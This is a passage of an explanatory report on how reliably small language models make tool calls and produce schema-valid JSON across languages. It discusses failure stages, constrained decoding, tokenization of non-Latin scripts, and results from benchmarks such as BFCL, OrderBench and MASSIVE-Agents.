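# How reliably small language models call tools and produce structured output in different languages

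## What a tool call is and where it can fail

A language model is a program that continues text, so by itself it cannot look up a forecast, book a train or change a file. Developers give it these abilities through tool calls, which many papers call "function calls". A tool call is structured text in which the model names a function and gives values for its arguments, so that other software can run the function. A model that works through a task by making tool calls and acting on the results is called an agent.

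Researchers have mostly tested tool calling on requests in English, and much of the attention has gone to large models on servers. Someone who writes in Igbo or Lao to an agent on a phone is using a language with far less training data and a model with less capacity to make up for that. How much less reliable tool calling becomes, and what would make it reliable again, depends on which part of the call fails.

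### From request to result

A developer writes a description of each available function, and a program puts these descriptions in the prompt, the text that the model reads, along with the user's request. The model does not run the functions. The description below is for a weather service function from an example in *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool calling in four languages. Its layout follows *Granite 4.2*, IBM's documentation for a family of models with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

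```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the forecast for a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "days": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["location", "days"]
  }
}
```

The part under "parameters" is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. This one requires text for the location and a whole number for the days. Output that parses and satisfies the schema is schema-valid, even if its content is wrong.

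The model then generates text. In IBM's worked example, a question about the weather in Boston, it first writes a few sentences of reasoning, noting that the user wants the weather and that there is a function for that, which takes a city. Then it writes the call between markers that show where the call begins and ends. A parser, which is ordinary software, looks for those markers and turns the text between them into a function name and a set of values. Model families format their calls differently, so whoever runs the model has to pick the matching parser. With the wrong parser, a correct call can be treated as plain text.

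The program then runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. An IBM guide to the older Granite 4 models shows the conversation at that point: the user's question, a message from the model containing a call but no text, and then a message with the role "tool".

### One request in two languages

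Suppose a user asks in English for the weather in New York over the next seven days. The right call is get_weather, with "New York" for location and 7 for days. If a user asks the same question in Hindi (अगले सात दिनों में न्यूयॉर्क का मौसम कैसा रहेगा?), the right call is identical, with "New York" still in Latin letters, because the function has not changed. Luo and colleagues built their tests on this principle, translating the request and leaving the function names, argument names and descriptions in English.

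The call can go wrong at five stages, and the model has to get through all of them.

The model must first recognise that it needs a tool call to answer a question about next week's weather. If it doesn't, it invents a fluent forecast, and downstream software doesn't catch the error because it never receives a call. Models also make unnecessary calls, such as querying the weather service when the user only asked what a monsoon is.

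Next, the model has to choose a function. If the prompt also describes get_current_weather, which takes only a city, a model that wrongly picks it gets real data back but answers the wrong question. The choice is easy with two functions, but many agents have hundreds. *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training* (Caldeira, 2026) attributes much of the apparent weakness of small models to these long lists. In tests with a catalogue of 443 functions, an 8-billion-parameter model given a short list could beat a 70-billion-parameter model that had to search the whole catalogue.

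The third stage is producing output that fits the schema. The Hindi request contains the word सात ("seven"). If the model copies that word into the days field, the call is invalid because the schema requires a whole number. The same mistake can happen when an English request spells out "seven". The software can at least detect this error, reject the call and ask for another. Developers can also prevent the error with constrained decoding, which blocks every token (a fragment of text) that would break the schema.

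A schema-valid call can still hold the wrong values. If the model writes the location in Hindi, as न्यूयॉर्क (New York), the call passes the check because the value is still a string, but a service that looks up cities by their English names finds nothing. This error is a language mismatch, meaning that an argument value is in a different language from the one the tool expects. The English request can fail at this stage in more ordinary ways, such as when the model asks for one day and the user wanted seven.

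Finally, the model has to use the result. It can fail here by reporting Fahrenheit temperatures to the Hindi speaker as Celsius, or by inventing a forecast when the service returns an error. A user's comment under Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) describes a similar failure. The model announced there, which has 2.6 billion parameters, fetched data in the wrong format and presented it as fact. The same user had no such trouble with Google's Gemma 4 E4B in a similar run. This is one anecdote, but it shows that a user can get a wrong answer even when every earlier step went well enough to return data.

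### The arithmetic of one call

Take a request that does need a call. Write D for the right decision to make one, F for the right function, S for schema-valid output, V for the right values and U for correct use of the result. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(success) = P(D) × P(F | D) × P(S | D, F) × P(V | D, F, S) × P(U | D, F, S, V)

where P(F | D) is the chance that the model picks the right function given that it rightly decided to call one, and so on along the line.

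Suppose the first four factors are each 95%. The chance of a correct call is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so nearly one call in five fails. A fifth factor of 95% lowers the chance of a right answer to 77%. If switching to Hindi affects only the argument values and reduces that factor to 60%, the chance of a correct call falls to 0.95³ × 0.60, or about 51%. A tester who sees only the two totals, 81% and 51%, cannot tell whether the model misread the Hindi or understood it but wrote a city name in the wrong script. Misreading would require a model that knows more Hindi, while a translation step might fix the script error.

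The formula does not require the stages to be independent, and they probably aren't. Each factor counts only the requests that passed every earlier stage. A weak model may look good at filling in values because only the easy requests reach that stage, so a low count of value errors in a language does not by itself show that the model fills in values well in that language.

Models also generate text partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. pass@1 is the average success rate of a single trial, and pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k independent trials succeed. If a model had an 81% chance of success on every task, pass^3 would be 0.81³, or about 53%. If it always failed on the same 19% of tasks and always succeeded on the rest, pass^3 would be 81%.

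Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports both an average score and pass^3 for several small models on the English part of Claw-Eval General, a test of agent tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B averages 62 and Gemma 4 E4B averages 56, while their pass^3 scores are 43 and 22. The gap between the two models is therefore 6 points on the average and 21 on pass^3, though the averages may include partial credit and so are not strictly pass@1. Pass^3 is the score that matters to someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised.

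### Small models and low-resource languages

A small model is a language model with up to about 10 billion parameters, though there is no agreed limit. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) sets the limit at 12 billion but includes a few models with about 20 billion. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 15 billion.

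A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, such as Igbo, Amharic or Lao. These groupings also vary from source to source. Luo and colleagues count Hindi and Chinese as high-resource and Igbo as low-resource. Even if a language has plenty of text on the web, a given model may not have been tested in it. Hindi, for example, is not among the twelve languages in which IBM says it tested Granite 4.2.

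The usual arguments for running agents on small models are lower cost, privacy and offline use. Sharma and Mehta put the cost saving for common agent calls at 10 to 30 times, based on published material rather than their own measurements. Liquid AI says its 2.6-billion-parameter model keeps data on the device, avoids a cloud bill and needs less than 2.5 gigabytes of memory. Cactus' *Needle 2* page reports that a tool-calling model with only 45 million parameters runs at 300 to 700 tokens a second on phones that cost less than $200.

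Depending on a provider is another worry. PyTorchKR's *BotPsy* (2026), an article on a Korean developers' forum, covers a 0.8-billion-parameter tool-calling model that Tether AI Research released in November 2026. The developer built it partly because cloud prices can change without notice and a provider can alter a model or cut off access to it.

The reasons these companies give matter most to people with a cheap phone, a patchy connection and no budget for cloud services, which is a common situation in many places where people speak low-resource languages. This link to language is an inference, since none of the companies gives language as a reason or says how many such users there are.

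It is unclear how well BotPsy would work for those users. Tether AI Research recommends it for English and did not evaluate it in Korean, which has far more text online than Igbo. It also advises against using the model for anything that involves money, personal information or health.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Most published figures on small models and tools come from one English-language benchmark, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It combines functions curated by experts with functions and prompts contributed by users. Some questions require single calls, several calls at once or calls in several programming languages. For others, the model should make no call.

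BFCL scores a call by parsing it into an abstract syntax tree, with the function name at the top and each argument on its own branch, and comparing the tree with a reference answer. Spacing and the order of named arguments don't affect the score. The method extends easily to thousands of functions because it never has to run them.

Exact-match scoring counts a call as correct only if the function name, argument names and values all match the reference. Luo and colleagues, who use this rule, acknowledge that it penalizes harmless differences in wording, but defend it because it shows whether software could execute the call without further help. The rule covers only the call, so it doesn't measure whether the model would have used the result correctly.

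Small models now do well on single calls in English. Taheri and colleagues tested several on the third version of BFCL, averaging scores over four types of question. Using its built-in calling format, Qwen-3 4B, a model from 2025, got 88.6% right on the curated functions and 81.5% on the user-contributed ones. Its scores rose to 94.1% and 86.7% when the team described the functions in ordinary instructions and had a separate copy of the model do nothing but make the calls. The same change raised Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini from 9.5% to 77.4% on the curated functions. Such a large gain can hardly come from understanding the requests better, so a BFCL score describes a model together with its calling format.

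Compression can also lower a model's score. Phones usually run models whose parameters have been rounded to about four bits each. This rounding lowered Qwen-3 4B's score by less than a percentage point when the model reasoned before answering, but it lowered the score of Google's Gemma-3 4B from 81.9% to 60.4%.

The fourth version of BFCL mixes single calls with longer agentic tasks, and scores on it are lower. Developers publish results from their own runs. The table draws on the two Liquid AI announcements and *Spark-X2.5-4B*, XHToken's page for a competing small model.

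| Model (parameters) | Liquid AI, August 2026 | Liquid AI, October 2026 | XHToken, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B (1.7 billion) | – | 71.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9.7 billion) | 60.1 | 62.8 | 66.1 |
| Spark-X2.5-4B (4 billion) | – | – | 65.1 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B (2.6 billion) | 56.9 | 55.9 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4.7 billion) | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (8 billion) | 46.4 | 48.3 | 36.9 |

Model size predicts little here. The smallest model in the table has the highest score, though its own maker ran the test, and Gemma 4 E4B trails models half its size. Scores also differ between runs. Gemma 4 E4B scores 48.3 in Liquid AI's October run and 36.9 in XHToken's, so a lead of a few points between two models from different tables means very little.

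IBM's Granite 4.2 models hint at what such English figures can leave out. The results in *granite 4.2 8b*, with the columns read in order of size, show the 3-billion and 8-billion models tied at 52.4 on the fourth version of BFCL and six points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions in English. On a short form of MMLU-ProX, which poses such questions in many languages, the larger model scores 61.1 and the smaller one 27.8. These questions involve no tools, so the gap does not measure failed calls, but the BFCL tie would not help anyone choose between the two models for a Hindi-speaking user.

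## Producing output that fits the schema

When a call breaks the schema, for example by putting the Hindi word सात ("seven") in the days field, software can reject it and ask again. Constrained decoding can instead prevent the error as the model generates the call. It is very good at making calls fit the schema, but its effect on their content is harder to predict.

### How constrained decoding works

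A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it picks one. Constrained decoding removes some of the tokens before the software picks.

The process starts with the schema, which a program turns into a grammar, a set of rules that spell out every permitted text. In simplified form, the grammar for the get_weather call is:

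```
call     =  { "location": string , "days": integer }
string   =  quotation mark, any characters, quotation mark
integer  =  optional minus sign, then digits from 0 to 9
```

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the loop that follows. At each step, the software takes the text so far, tries every token as a continuation and checks whether the result could still become a permitted text. This gives a list of ones and zeros called a mask. The software sets the probability of every token marked zero to zero, then rescales the others so that they add up to one. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the formula, which in plain notation is

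q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is legal, and q(v) = 0 if it is not

where p(v) is the model's own probability for v, and Z is the sum of p over all the legal tokens.

Suppose the model has written `{"location": "New York", "days": ` and is about to fill in the number. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| a quotation mark (the start of "सात") | 0.60 | 0 |
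| 7 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| other tokens, all illegal here | 0.10 | 0 |

Z is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, so the mask raises the probability of 7 from 0.24 to 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. This makes the correct value likely only because the model already gave 7 a higher probability than 1, and rescaling keeps the ratio between legal tokens the same. If the model had misread सात and given 1 the higher probability, the mask would have produced a valid request for one day. The finished call also doesn't show that 70% of the probability was on text the schema forbids.

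The grammar has to be built from the request's own schema. A general JSON grammar would accept "सात" ("seven") where the schema requires a number, because a quoted word is legal JSON. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared schema-specific grammars, a general JSON grammar and no grammar on 100 requests, each with its own schema. Every model tested did significantly better with a grammar built from the schema than with the general one, and the general grammar did better than no grammar.

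How much constrained decoding slows a model depends on the software. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured two common tools. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and slowed most of them by 9 to 13%. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that constrained decoding can speed up generation by 50%, while another team, discussed below, measured waits 3.6 to 8.2 times as long. If constrained decoding will run on a phone, its speed is worth measuring there.

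### Errors that a mask can repair

Chavan tested five models on 14 tasks, such as filling in a schema, calling functions and extracting data from a receipt. Both tools raised every model to 100% schema-valid output. The table shows the models' scores when they wrote freely and their content scores with XGrammar.

| Model | Schema-valid, free | Content right, free | Content right, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
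| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 14 tasks, a score of 92.9% means one failure. In the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini found the right prices but wrote them as text, "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. When the mask forced them to write numbers, both models got the task fully right. The Hindi सात ("seven") would be the same kind of error if the model knows what the word means.

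Sometimes the JSON itself is fine but the text around it is wrong. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 1,319 school arithmetic problems and counted an answer as usable only if it arrived as JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field. When the prompt didn't ask for JSON or give any other format instructions, the models solved 77 to 85% of the problems but, unsurprisingly, produced no usable output.

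When a short prompt asked for JSON, Gemma 2 9B solved 88.4% of the problems, but none of its outputs were usable because it wrapped each JSON object in Markdown code-block markers. GPT-4o, which is not a small model, did the same, solving 95.7% of the problems with no usable outputs. Small size therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may contribute. In a test on clinical notes, *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) found that software could not locate a structured object in the reply in about 20% of failures for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 2.4% of failures for 14-billion-parameter models.

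These failures are easy to fix. A few lines of code can strip the marks, and Galeone and colleagues used a fallback parser that does this to count the correct answers. They also used a larger model to analyze the failures and rewrite the prompt. Without a mask, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and usable to between 84 and 87% for the three small models and to 95% for GPT-4o.

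### Valid objects with the wrong content

A mask does not prevent an error that the schema permits. One of Chavan's tasks required a web search followed by an email. Qwen3-0.6B only ever made the search call, with or without a mask, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

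Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, counted such errors on a larger scale. Three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each worked on 1,000 problems, including two-step arithmetic and keeping track of who holds a key after two swaps. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON. In another the decoder enforced a schema with room for the answer only. Out of every 100 outputs, the results were:

| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
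|---|---|---|
| Invalid, so software catches it | 38.5 | 0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Valid and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The middle row shows the valid-but-wrong rate, the share of all outputs that satisfy the schema but contain the wrong content. Enforcing the schema removed every failure that software could have caught, but it produced slightly fewer usable right answers than before. In the first condition, another 7.7% of outputs contained the right answer but did not satisfy the schema. A mask should have made those answers usable, but other answers got worse at the same time.

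The mask's effect also differed between models, which the average doesn't show. SmolLM2-1.7B, which was poor at writing JSON without the mask, did better with it, while both Qwen2.5 models did worse. A larger Qwen2.5 model, Qwen2.5-3B, also did worse. Its share of right answers fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, and its valid-but-wrong rate rose from 43.6% to 75.2%.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) looks at errors with more obvious consequences. It introduces OrderBench, a benchmark of 300 restaurant orders for a seven-item menu. The model must turn each order into an object that accepts it, asks for clarification or refuses on safety grounds. The paper tests four models twice, once with the schema only described in the prompt and once with it also enforced. Each table cell gives the two results in that order.

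| Model | Schema-valid | Fully right | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |

"Fully right" is a strict standard that fails an order for leaving out a default size, so Gemma's 2% makes its orders look less useful than they were. Unsafe acceptance is more serious, because it means the model accepted an order it should have stopped due to an allergy, a diet or an item that wasn't on the menu. Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, Qwen3-30B-A3B ordered both with avocado.

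### Why enforcing a schema can lower accuracy

In a calendar task from Ray's work, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into calls with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. With JSON requested in the prompt, every call was valid and 91.5% were right. With the same schema enforced, every call was still valid but only 48.0% were right. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and the model booked 180 minutes, which the schema allowed because it only required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1.

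This drop is odd because the unconstrained outputs already satisfied the schema. A mask can change an output only where the model would otherwise have picked a forbidden token, so it should have changed almost nothing here. On OrderBench, the two larger models also wrote only valid objects without constraints, and enforcing the schema moved their scores by less than two points. Of the 104 calendar failures, 102 were wrong only in the duration. Something else probably differed in the constrained run, perhaps the order of the fields or the spacing the decoder required. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed between two programs for serving models, and attributes such losses to the setup as a whole. The 43.5-point drop is therefore a good reason to test one's own setup, but a poor estimate of how much masking lowers scores in general.

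The arithmetic losses are simpler to explain, because a schema with room only for the answer leaves the model no space to work it out. When Ray let four small models reason first and packaged the answer as JSON afterwards, 40.7% of answers were both correct and usable, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema. The test had only 20 problems of each type.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and four closed commercial ones. They found that most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format, before any mask was applied. The same remedy, separating the reasoning from the formatting, recovered most of that loss. Most of the recent closed models lost little or no accuracy. The remedy uses extra tokens, which matters on a phone.

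Galeone and colleagues got even worse results from constrained decoding, with 15 to 52% of answers both usable and correct. But their prompt did not describe the format the decoder enforced, and few developers would deliberately leave that out.

### When enforcement is worth it

Enforcing a schema turns some invalid outputs, which software would catch, into right answers and others into valid but wrong calls, which it executes. In Ray's main test, enforcement removed 53.2 invalid outputs per 100 from SmolLM2. Of these, 15.8 became right answers and 37.4 became valid but wrong calls. If a caught failure does 1 unit of harm, through a retry or an apology, and a wrong call does k units, enforcement reduces total harm when 37.4k is less than 53.2, or k is below about 1.4. The limit is 0.9 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so enforcement helps these models only if executing a wrong call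 is less harmful than catching an invalid one. That may be true for a weather lookup but probably not for a payment.

Schema enforcement did better on OrderBench, where unsafe acceptances fell for both small models. Part of that drop may be an artefact of the scoring. Llama 3.1 8B made the right accept-or-refuse decision on 74.3% of orders when only 68.7% of its outputs were schema-valid, so the scoring evidently included outputs that a schema check would have rejected. Such a check might therefore have stopped some of the unsafe orders counted in the condition without enforcement.

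Sharma and Mehta are much more optimistic. In their survey, they argue that enforced schemas and validators, which are programs that check a call before it runs, let small models match or beat large ones at function calling. Their supporting table shows an 8-billion-parameter model with an enforced schema ahead of a large model without one, but they label the values "representative" and ask readers to fill in their own measurements. Their measure of cost per successful task also counts any call that satisfies the schema and runs without an error as a success, which would include the 180-minute meeting with Leo.

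Part of the claim has better evidence. In Chavan's test, Llama 3.2 1B with a mask scored 98.6% on content, while the 3-billion-parameter version without one scored 77.7%. But the same mask raised the larger model's score to 99.1%, and on OrderBench, with the schema enforced for every model, GPT-OSS 120B got 81.3% of orders fully right and Llama 3.1 8B got 36.0%. Enforcing a schema can help a small model catch up when the difficulty is in the format, but it helps little when the difficulty is in understanding the request.

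Validators can check more than whether output fits a schema. Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the safety rules and refusing to run it if the check fails. This would stop the satay noodles but let through the second bowl with avocado, because that is a possible order and recognizing the mistake requires understanding the request. Large models also produce valid output with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, while the best one extracted 83.0% of values correctly from text.

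### JSON in other scripts

Chavan, Galeone and colleagues, Ray and Li report no tests outside English. Masking carries over to other languages because a mask checks the output, whatever the language of the request. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses a mask in a different task, labelling the words of a sentence. The mask forces the model to copy the input words exactly, which prevents output that software can't parse. The model's ability to put the right content into the permitted form may not carry over.

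JSON allows any script inside a quoted string, but its numbers must use the digits 0–9 and its punctuation must be ASCII. The Hindi digit ७ (7) is therefore not a valid JSON number, and the wide comma used in Chinese text cannot separate two fields. A mask built from the schema prevents both errors. The four tests were in English, so they do not show how often small models make these errors.

The masking software also has a weakness with non-Latin text. Computers usually store text in an encoding called UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Devanagari character. "New York" takes 8 bytes and its Hindi form, न्यूयॉर्क, takes 27. Many model families, including Qwen, Llama 3 and Phi-4, use vocabularies whose tokens are byte sequences that can start or end in the middle of a character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the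 letter अ, which is stored as the bytes E0 A4 85. One OpenAI vocabulary splits it into a token for E0 A4 and another for 85, neither of which is a complete character.

A masking tool that works character by character can't handle such a fragment. Firestone and colleagues found this fault in Synchromesh and SynCode when the grammar contained non-English symbols. SynCode crashed on all 100 attempts to produce a single emoji. After the team rewrote it to check bytes, it never crashed, and 62% of the emojis were right. In a benchmark of Hindi tool calls, a crash like this would look like a weakness of the model. The problem doesn't affect every script equally, since the Qwen3 vocabulary kept every character whole in the team's Serbian Cyrillic example.

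Byte-level masks guarantee that a model outputs real characters, but those characters can still be wrong. *Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026) gave models the first bytes of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters to complete. Qwen3.5-4B produced strictly valid text 87.0% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B 49.0%. When a sentence made clear which character was needed, they completed it correctly in only 2.4% and 1.0% of cases, respectively. These results show that a model can complete a character with valid bytes and still get it wrong. However, the rates are weak evidence about ordinary writing, because the test cuts characters where a model's own vocabulary might never cut them.

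Lists of permitted values raise a similar problem. Say the weather function has a unit field that accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and a Hindi speaker asks for सेल्सियस (Celsius). Without a mask, the model might copy the Hindi word, and the software would reject it. With a mask, the model has to choose one of the two English words. If it understands the request, it will choose "celsius" and the call will work. But if it has put 2% of its probability on "celsius", 3% on "fahrenheit" and the rest on text the mask blocks, rescaling gives 40% and 60%, and the user will probably get Fahrenheit. Such errors should be more common in languages the model knows badly, though none of these studies has measured this.

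A third permitted value such as "unclear" would let the model avoid choosing between the other two, but the model might not use it. OrderBench had an option to ask for clarification, and Qwen3-30B-A3B still accepted a burger with pineapple, which was not on the menu. Software could also monitor Z, the total probability of the legal tokens, and ask the user to confirm when Z is very low. Moon and colleagues suggest counting how often the mask has to intervene as a related diagnostic during training.

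Developers might also try to prevent language mismatches by allowing only Latin letters in the location field. In a small test of masking by script in *CHERRY* (2026), blocking Korean tokens on a Korean prompt cut the number of Korean characters in the output from 46 to 9. The remaining characters got through as byte fragments, which the mask was designed not to block. Even a perfect mask would accept a Hindi or Korean place name spelled in Latin letters, which the weather service might not recognise.

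The English wording of the schema may also matter, because the model reads the field names as it writes them. When Le changed only one field name, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, Qwen2.5-7B's score on school arithmetic rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. The experiment didn't compare languages, so it doesn't show whether Hindi field names would help a Hindi speaker.

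### Following format instructions outside English

*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest direct evidence on small models. It translates an English instruction-following test into 14 Indic languages. A program can check whether a model followed each instruction, such as using a given keyword, writing three paragraphs or answering in JSON. Native speakers verified the translations, leaving 321 prompts that were sound in every language. The table gives the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction.

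| Model | English | Hindi | Odia | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.4% | 30.5% | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0% | 66.4% | 47.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 74.1% | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9% | 75.1% | 38.0% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6% | 42.7% | 17.1% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 53.6% | 28.0% | 38.2% |

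English scores don't reliably predict scores in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B are level in English, but the smaller Gemma is ahead by more than 20 points in Hindi. Larger models score higher within each family, and the smallest models' scores fall by more than half on average from English to the other languages.

Most of this loss probably comes from problems other than format. Models followed format instructions relatively well and had more trouble with keywords and with switching languages. They scored 11 to 16 points lower in Hindi than in English on format and most other kinds of instruction, but 28 points lower when the Hindi prompt required an answer in English, usually with rules about capital letters. Tool calls similarly require the model to produce English field names from a Hindi request. Constrained decoding can supply those names, but the model still has to write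 the free-text values.

Jayakumar and colleagues group JSON with the test's four other format instructions, so the score for JSON alone could be worse than the group's. *M-IFEval* (2025) gives some reason to suspect that it is. Averaged over eight models in English, Spanish, French and Japanese, models followed the JSON instruction 67.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for bullet points and 92.3% for adding a title. These averages do not separate English from the other three languages.

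Tests of structured output in different languages mostly cover larger models. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) had models read a description of a household and write out its objects and their relations as a JSON graph. GPT-4o scored 93.3 in English, 81.9 in Spanish, 71.6 in Thai and 55.1 in Arabic. The score gives partial credit for the right objects and relations, so it reflects both how well the model understood the text and how well it produced the format. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also disrupted the JSON of most open-weight models, so a model that reasons first may still need a mask when it writes the call.

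*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) measured parsing failures in models used to score other models' work. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote almost perfect JSON in most settings but failed often in Greek when told to reason step by step. Some models returned valid JSON with every field empty, which would pass a schema that only requires text.

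Languages with more training text do not always have fewer failures. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), a test for social bias, recorded how often software could not process a model's answer. English had the lowest failure rate and Catalan the second lowest, while Luxembourgish and Spanish had the highest. Spanish has far more text than Catalan, so details such as the wording of the prompt may matter as much as the amount of text.

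None of these tests compares a small model's tool calls in a low-resource language with and without a mask. Such a comparison may be most needed for the smallest models, which made syntax errors in a test of function choice across 52 languages. It would have to count valid but wrong calls separately, since a mask would eliminate syntax errors whether or not the model understood the request.

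## Choosing the right function across languages and model sizes

A call that fits its schema is still useless if it names the wrong function. *MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models choose the right function in 52 languages. It covered 21 models, including one family that ranges from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came out between 2023 and April 2025, so current small models would probably score higher. The differences between sizes and languages are more useful than the scores themselves, because every model received the same requests.

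### How MASSIVE-Agents works

The requests come from MASSIVE, an older collection of commands to voice assistants. People had already labelled each command with the user's aim and with details such as a time or a name. Kulkarni and colleagues turned the aim into a function name and the details into arguments, so "set an alarm for nine am this week" becomes:

```
alarm.set(time="nine am", date="this week")
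```

The 55 functions and their arguments have English names in every language. The argument values are copied from the user's words, so a Hindi request needs Hindi values. The weather service in the earlier example instead required an English city name, whatever the language of the request.

The team removed 933 English requests by hand, for example because a label was wrong or the request needed several calls. It then dropped translations that had poor grammar or spelling, or whose labellers disagreed. This left 47,020 of about 152,000 requests, an average of 904 per language, but English has 1,952, Hindi 185 and Khmer 53. The Hindi requests use only 39 of the 55 functions, so a gap between Hindi and English may partly reflect which requests were kept.

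All 21 models answered a sample of 9,741 requests, about 190 in most languages. Fourteen of them also answered the full set, with similar results. The instructions and function descriptions were in English, and the prompt was usually longer than 12,000 tokens. Caldeira found that small models do much better with a short list of functions, which suggests that the long prompts put them at a disadvantage.

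Each model received two scores. Function selection accuracy is the share of requests for which the model named the right function, regardless of the arguments. Exact-match accuracy also requires every argument to match the reference. This is strict because "9 am" does not match "nine am", and the main prompt has no instruction to copy the user's wording. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that looser scoring could raise the results considerably. The best model, Amazon's Nova Premier, averaged 34.05% on exact matches.

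### Function choice in one model family

Averaged over all 52 languages, function selection in Meta's Llama family rose from 2.50% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 81.07% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Exact matches rose from 0.23% to 25.61%. The table shows function selection, in percent, for four of the models.

| Language | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
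|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.2 | 63.7 | 75.3 | 87.9 |
| Italian | 38.6 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| Thai | 44.5 | 69.6 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Hindi | 30.8 | 61.6 | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| Swahili | 12.6 | 31.9 | 62.3 | 70.7 |
| Javanese | 7.9 | 29.6 | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| Amharic | 0.5 | 15.7 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Average of 52 | 21.4 | 53.7 | 70.3 | 81.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model chose functions about as well in Hindi as in English, and better in Italian and Thai. It did worse in languages with less training text. The writing system can't be the main reason, because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and the model did far worse in it than in Hindi. The 3-billion-parameter model was already much weaker in Hindi, and in Amharic it named the right function for one of 191 requests.

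Dividing exact matches by correct function selections gives the share of correctly chosen functions that also had the right arguments. For the 405-billion-parameter model, this share fell from 53% in English to 17% in Amharic, a steeper fall than in its function-selection accuracy. The model usually chose the right function for Amharic requests but wrote the arguments in a form that the test rejected. The 3-billion-parameter model seldom chose the right function. The 8-billion-parameter model chose the right function for only 30 Amharic requests and got the whole call right for only one of them.

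### Points lost and share kept

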